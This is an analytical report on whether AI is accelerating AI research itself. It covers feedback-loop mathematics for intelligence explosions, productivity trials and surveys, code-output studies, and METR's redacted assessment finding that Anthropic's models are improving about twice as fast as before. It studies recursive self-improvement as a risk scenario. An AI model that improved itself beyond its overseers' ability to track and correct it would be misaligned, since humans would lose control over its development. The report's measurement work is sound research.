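The rule that *s* × *r* must be above 1 also applies if AI can do only some of the research tasks, provided that the other tasks don't block progress completely. If *r* is 1.25, AI would have to account for more than 80% of research effort before the loop could sustain itself. Progress can speed up before then because AI's share of the work is rising, but that source of acceleration ends when there is nothing left to automate.

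Cunningham and colleagues show how the unautomated part of AI research can hold back progress. In their example, a training process has two stages that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one stage a thousand times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve twofold at most.

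AI would probably make its biggest early contributions where a computer can check the result, such as making a model run faster on the same chips. New model designs take much longer to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that capabilities useful for improving algorithms could improve rapidly while broader ones lag behind, in which case most of the economy would see little of the acceleration. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, is more optimistic about AI's ability to do research. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years. The comparison works best for problems with a clear test of success. AI research also differs from mathematics in that testing an idea can require a large share of a company's chips.

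Data could be a bottleneck too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can already generate mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and use them to train the next model. This works much less well in fields where answers are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most apparent progress in algorithms is actually progress in data. Companies can gain from filtering their existing data only once, but AI may be able to help them build new training exercises for a long time.

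### The time it takes to train a successor

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain in efficiency immediately helping researchers find the next one. But many gains become useful only after a company has trained a new model, which can take months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines how this delay affects the mathematics. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time."

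In the continuous version with *r* = 1.25, efficiency rises about 1,800-fold in six months and becomes infinite before the end of the eighth month. If AI researchers can use their improvements only when a new generation arrives every three months, the same equation gives a tenfold gain after six months and a 210-fold gain after a year. Growth still speeds up, but a thousandfold gain takes about 15 months instead of six.

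Ord proves that if every generation takes the same time, the model can never reach infinity by any particular date, however much each generation improves on the last. Only a finite number of generations fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. The model can reach infinity only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation is fast enough, but Kurzweil's intervals of 14, 7, 4.7 and 3.5 years shrink too slowly. When generation times shrink fast enough, even a fixed improvement in each generation is sufficient.

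In an early model that Ord describes, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff assumed that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Chip factories can't be rebuilt at that pace, and Ord doubts that any important part of the cycle could get arbitrarily short. He estimates that one cycle takes decades for a new generation of chip-making equipment, months for better initial training and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. AI could repeat the quickest cycle very often, but the gains would soon run out without a better underlying model.

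He thinks it plausible that progress will go through several phases. It starts at the pace of human research, and its growth rate climbs while AI shortens each cycle. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit. Someone who measured progress during the climb might fit a hyperbola to it and predict that it would become infinite, even though the growth rate was about to stop rising.

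Hardly anyone expects literally infinite growth, so ruling it out doesn't settle much. Ord's more useful point is that rising growth rates are easy to misread. If a capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, fitting the standard equation would produce a hyperbola, but other equations fit the same pattern and never become infinite. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because the returns could change later. He adds that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

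### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues puts numbers on the loop as it stands, with AI doing only part of the research. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding staff and training compute. Instead of assuming that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, they split the connection into two steps: better software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

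*r* × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. With *r* = 1, the loop breaks even when doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

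Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate of the actual figure with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from around that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that a model of similar strength made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds a little under 50% to research effort, and the left side of the condition comes to about 0.56. They conclude that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining.

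The staff acknowledge that their fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only one part of research effort, so an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make research four times as fast. The table shows the strength of the loop under other assumptions, with *r* still at 1. The 1.4-fold and twofold figures are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

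| Gain in productivity | Loop strength if labour is all of research effort | Loop strength if labour is a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Every value is below 1, but changing either of two fixed assumptions could overturn the conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, *r* is 2.1, and the value in the fourfold case rises to 1.2. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which models probably became more useful. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return is likely rising. In METR's note of the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

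Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually enthusiastic about new technology, was more sceptical. In September 2026 he calculated that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, meaning its strength is 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a required increase of only about 1.8 times. Their formula gives an increase within Naam's range if the fourfold gain is right but labour makes up a third of research effort, or if labour makes up all of it and the gain is only 1.4-fold. The two results could therefore differ this much even if both assumed the same form of loop.

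If the loop needs to strengthen by less than a factor of two, a year or two of better models might be enough, but if it needs to become ten times stronger, AI would probably have to take over far more of the research first. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also cites the short research tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI. By contrast, METR guessed that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Smith.

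Ord's paper doesn't estimate the loop's present strength, so it is compatible with either result. It mainly concerns what would follow if the loop crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' condition shows whether growth would speed up at a given moment, but Ord finds that even a loop well above the threshold needn't head toward infinity.

The best way to test Naam's estimate against Cunningham and colleagues' would be to measure how much more research progress a team makes with a better model when its people and chips stay the same. A company could randomly assign teams to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4.8, give them equal compute for experiments, and measure how far each team reduces the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. With *r* = 1, a self-sustaining loop would require the teams with the newer model to progress about 12 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues'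 calculation predicts about four times, and Naam's range corresponds to 1.3 to 1.6 times. Even a fairly small trial could distinguish between those predictions. The trial would have to run for months, because AI may find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down, and companies would have to repeat it as new models came out.

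## Trials and workplace studies of how much AI speeds up work

A trial that randomly gave research teams an older or a newer AI model would test the feedback loop fairly directly. Experiments so far have been smaller, randomising single programming tasks or beginners in a biology laboratory. Other studies follow developers at work without randomisation. AI often helps a great deal with particular steps, but the gain is usually smaller when researchers measure something closer to finished work.

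### What randomisation can establish

Developers who use AI heavily may get more done for reasons other than AI, such as having newer projects or more enthusiasm. They may also save AI for the tasks it handles best. Researchers can remove both problems by flipping a coin to decide whether AI is allowed on each task, because the two groups of tasks then differ only by chance. If the tasks with AI take less time, and the difference is too large to be luck, permission to use AI caused it.

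A trial's result applies only to the people, tasks and models in that trial, and the models change fastest. METR's first trial with software developers ran from February to June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. By the time METR reported on a second trial in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

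### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

In the first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. After the predictions, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

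| Source of the estimate | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence for this.

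Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per expected hour of work on the tasks done with AI. After adjusting for the extra time those tasks took, that is roughly a quarter more code per hour actually worked. Measuring productivity in lines of code would therefore have shown a gain in this trial.

The developers Becker and colleagues studied knew their projects unusually well, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they were more familiar with. The researchers don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general. It could easily have helped a newcomer to the same code, or someone starting a small project from scratch.

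### The tasks that went missing

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect, although the change among the returning developers is large.

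By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's study, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were not submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

A trial can miss even a big effect if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. With AI, the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

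METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how large. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, it estimated a speedup of about 20%.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer never finished any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and also trials that randomise developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but those who refuse to give up AI would be even less likely to join.

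### Perceived speed and perceived value

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they measure people's beliefs about AI's effect. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

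Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. For example, a researcher who used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis might now spend 30 hours on it and use AI in the other ten to build dashboards that would have taken her 90 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth as much to her project as 30 hours of analysis, the value of her week's work has risen only 1.5-fold.

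Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and found a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the respondents and the trial participants were different people doing different work. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

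If the respondents overestimated their speed by the same ratio as the developers in the first trial, a perceived threefold gain would be a real twofold gain. The ratio for newer tools is unknown. The same doubt applies to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

Workers in general report more modest gains. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in 2026, and they reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of the tasks where it did most or all of it.

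### Much more code, a few more releases

Company records can cover long periods and many people, but they usually count activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The chief technology officer measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for checking before they join the main code. The records covered 802 developers. Among the 564 active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

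The company didn't randomise who used AI, so He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, relative to co-workers whose use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimates of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss part of an effect that grows with use.

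Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. A short trial would measure little more than the initial jump, while a trial long enough to measure the rest would involve models that companies had already replaced. The later growth is harder to attribute to AI because productive developers also use it more. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which is consistent with the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

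The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

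Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss slower damage. Spending per pull request on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen on AI and set no limit on its use.

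A pull request is still several steps away from a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

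| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The way the study measured output could explain part of the decline. It followed developers for about 30 weeks after adoption, so slower projects may not have reached a release yet. Releases could also contain more than they used to. The release figures come from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, and the study couldn't measure code quality directly.

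Evidence from app stores makes it less likely that these problems explain the whole decline. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 on most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

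Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that AI has not taken over from humans, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If both inputs are equally important at first, the research-effort formula above would limit the gain from unlimited AI output to 26% at that elasticity. The limit would rise if AI also took over the later stages.

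With earlier tools, there was a similar gap between how much code AI wrote and how much output rose. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Nearly all the gains went to experienced programmers. The data end in 2024, before most developers had coding agents.

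A rise in software releases can have causes other than AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports that Python packages created after ChatGPT's launch averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for packages from 2014. But the average had already reached ten in 2019, possibly because new software had made publishing updates easier.

### Research projects and laboratory work

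Research has no equivalent of the release count, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked experts to judge the finished work. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to additional chips for each question. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' answer as a conference reviewer would.

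The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People gave them logistical help, including a fix for a software bug, but did none of the engineering for the experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The papers nonetheless scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

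The agents were weakest at deciding what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, inconclusive tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents' own AI reviewers kept recommending rejection and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach.

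Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. No human team attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, were among the researchers, but the team released its reviews and much of the other evidence so that others could check its judgment. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol with different agent software failed in much the same way. These results don't show how much faster a good researcher would work with such an agent doing the engineering.

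Laboratory work includes steps that a language model can't carry out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

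Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. The intermediate results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

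Unlike the programmers, the AI users became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better instructions. The trial also tested whether beginners could learn unfamiliar procedures, so it is weak evidence of how much AI would speed up trained biologists.

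## Records from inside the AI companies

Open-source programmers and beginners in a laboratory differ greatly from the teams that build new AI models. Only the AI companies know how many people and chips they use to build a model and how good their unreleased models are, and they choose what to publish. The best outside check so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence.

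### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees examined Anthropic's research from inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, according to its summary, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased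 models.

In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

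METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion only because of other evidence.

### Twice the old pace

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how it works. Anthropic combines scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the two sets, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with public ones. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits a line in two pieces and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

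| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate when it released Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

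METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. These models are the most direct evidence of Anthropic's current pace. But adding unreleased models mainly at the end of a series can exaggerate a speedup, because they enter the data months earlier than they would have on release. The series also includes an unreleased model from 2022, but one is not enough to remove this concern.

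A single jump can also look like a faster trend. If a company gains 15 points every year, with one extra jump of six points, it gains 21 points in the year of the jump, 1.4 times its usual pace, then returns to 15. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with the Claude Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. METR's data count against a jump with no later speedup. thezvi likewise writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time step, but that the newer internal models make this hard to maintain.

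The result also depends on the comparison period. METR's recent trend line rises by 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5.

### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

Before METR's investigation, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested several ordinary explanations for Mythos's high scores. The scores might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on the ECI. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. That would bring forward gains that Anthropic could not keep repeating at the same rate.

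The later internal models make a fluke less likely. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training and is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Some changes in how Anthropic used its chips could still have contributed, since a company can move compute from initial training to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster.

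The possibility that Anthropic was catching up to OpenAI is harder to dismiss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the pace of progress on the public ECI frontier roughly doubled once, in 2024. That speedup came mainly from OpenAI's models, which led the index at the time. Anthropic's models showed no speedup that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at different times, Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

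This would explain why the public frontier has kept rising at about 14 points a year while one company's trend has become steeper. It would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR suggests the lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would inflate the 1.9, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

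METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about what is driving the faster pace now. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, an 80% share means that it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI, compared with nearly 1.5 times if AI's share were only just over half.

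METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but its reasons are redacted, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In the published findings, METR says that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. It also had headcount data and records of which staff had contributed to particular advances, which could help separate the effect of AI from that of hiring. However, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

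A late start with reinforcement learning would make Anthropic's trend steeper but then fairly straight, while growing help from AI could keep bending it upward. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, but one year of AECI scores is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The public ECI should eventually help, because if Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps improving at twice its old pace, the public frontier must also speed up.

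### How much faster would researchers have to work?

To double the pace of AI progress, each researcher would have to work more than twice as fast. Cotra works backward from the overall speedup in three steps.

The first step separates the two sources of growth in effective compute, software and training compute. If each used to provide half of that growth and training compute is growing no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If software used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the total speedup and AI's part in it.

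Her second step accounts for experiments. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to research effort, as in the √(*LE*) formula, labour must rise by the square of the desired speedup, so a two- to threefold gain in software progress requires four to nine times as much effective labour.

In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who move faster also exhaust the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months AI must be speeding up labour perhaps tenfold, although she says much higher or lower figures are plausible. A tenfold speedup is like giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes, which is worth far more than hiring ten times as many people.

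In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up a company by the same amount. If the employees overestimated by the same ratio as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the model actually made them about eight times as productive, but nobody has measured that ratio at Anthropic.

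Earlier outside estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, posted before the Mythos announcement, put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The post calls this very unlikely.

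An increase from 1.6 to ten in about half a year would be extraordinary. The early estimate may have been too low, but the doubling that Cotra starts from may also be an overestimate, or AI may have contributed less to it than METR thinks. Her second step also depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If it replaces them poorly, AI would have to help in another way, such as by making each experiment cheaper.

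### From lines of code to research

Anthropic has published much more about code than about research progress. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code. Tom's Hardware lists two other company figures. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

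The share of code that Claude writes does not measure how much faster people work. If each engineer's code output rose eightfold and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, engineers would still have written 1.6 times as much code themselves as before. That would be odd for people who now mostly direct and review AI. Either Claude's share was well above 80%, or something other than AI also raised output.

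Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research each person was producing (Kwa 2026). He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before 2025. Under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output in every model he tried. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

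A simple model of the reasoning has two kinds of work, coding and everything else. AI speeds up only coding, and researchers divide their time to get the most research done. The elasticity *σ* describes how easily coding can replace other work. The table shows how much total output rises when the amount of code rises eightfold. These figures illustrate the method and are not Kwa's results.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
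|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One third | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One half | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

At *σ* = 1, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and output rises by 8 raised to the power of that share. The other columns give similar results because two effects largely cancel out. When coding easily replaces other work, people do much more of it, so it takes a smaller improvement in AI to produce eight times as much code. Kwa's conclusion therefore doesn't depend much on *σ*, but it does depend on the share of time people spent coding before. In this model, output more than doubles only if that share was more than about a third.

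The assumption about the code is harder to defend. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. At *σ* = 1, the overall gain for someone who used to spend half their time coding is then 2-fold instead of 2.8-fold. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Studies of other programmers also found that lines of code rose far more than finished work.

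Even if Kwa is right, a twofold gain in labour would make software progress only 1.4 times as fast, given Cotra's equal weights for labour and experiments. Kwa's calculation covers the spring of 2026, and AI may have helped much more by October, but the code figures alone cannot explain METR's result.

### Shorter tasks on real work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude "leads", which means carrying out the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that this share, as rated by its own models, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI reduced the time for 26% of the work to zero and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

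In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. That month, it also published success rates for AI on its researchers' real tasks, grouped by task length. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI updated its own data in November.

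Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do alone. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's because he allows for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google (41 times his figure) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times his figure).

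Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while someone who knows it well may need as little as a tenth of the time. Even a full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. Real tasks are also less tidy than benchmark tasks.

The growth rate matters more for forecasts. If real tasks were 33 times shorter but lengthened at the benchmark rate, they would be only five doublings behind, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend, which implies that it should have roughly doubled.

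Four months is a short period, and researchers may change what they ask AI to do. Once a model handles easy 20-minute tasks reliably, they may give it harder 20-minute tasks, and its success rate at that length could stay the same even though the model has improved. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would remove this problem. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a growth rate.

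AI can also produce a large speedup through short tasks if people divide their work into pieces it can do. METR learned at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and had done little fully autonomous work. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers soon than against AI helping them now. His figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's 1.9 comes from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data on task lengths. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

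### What Anthropic disclosed

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

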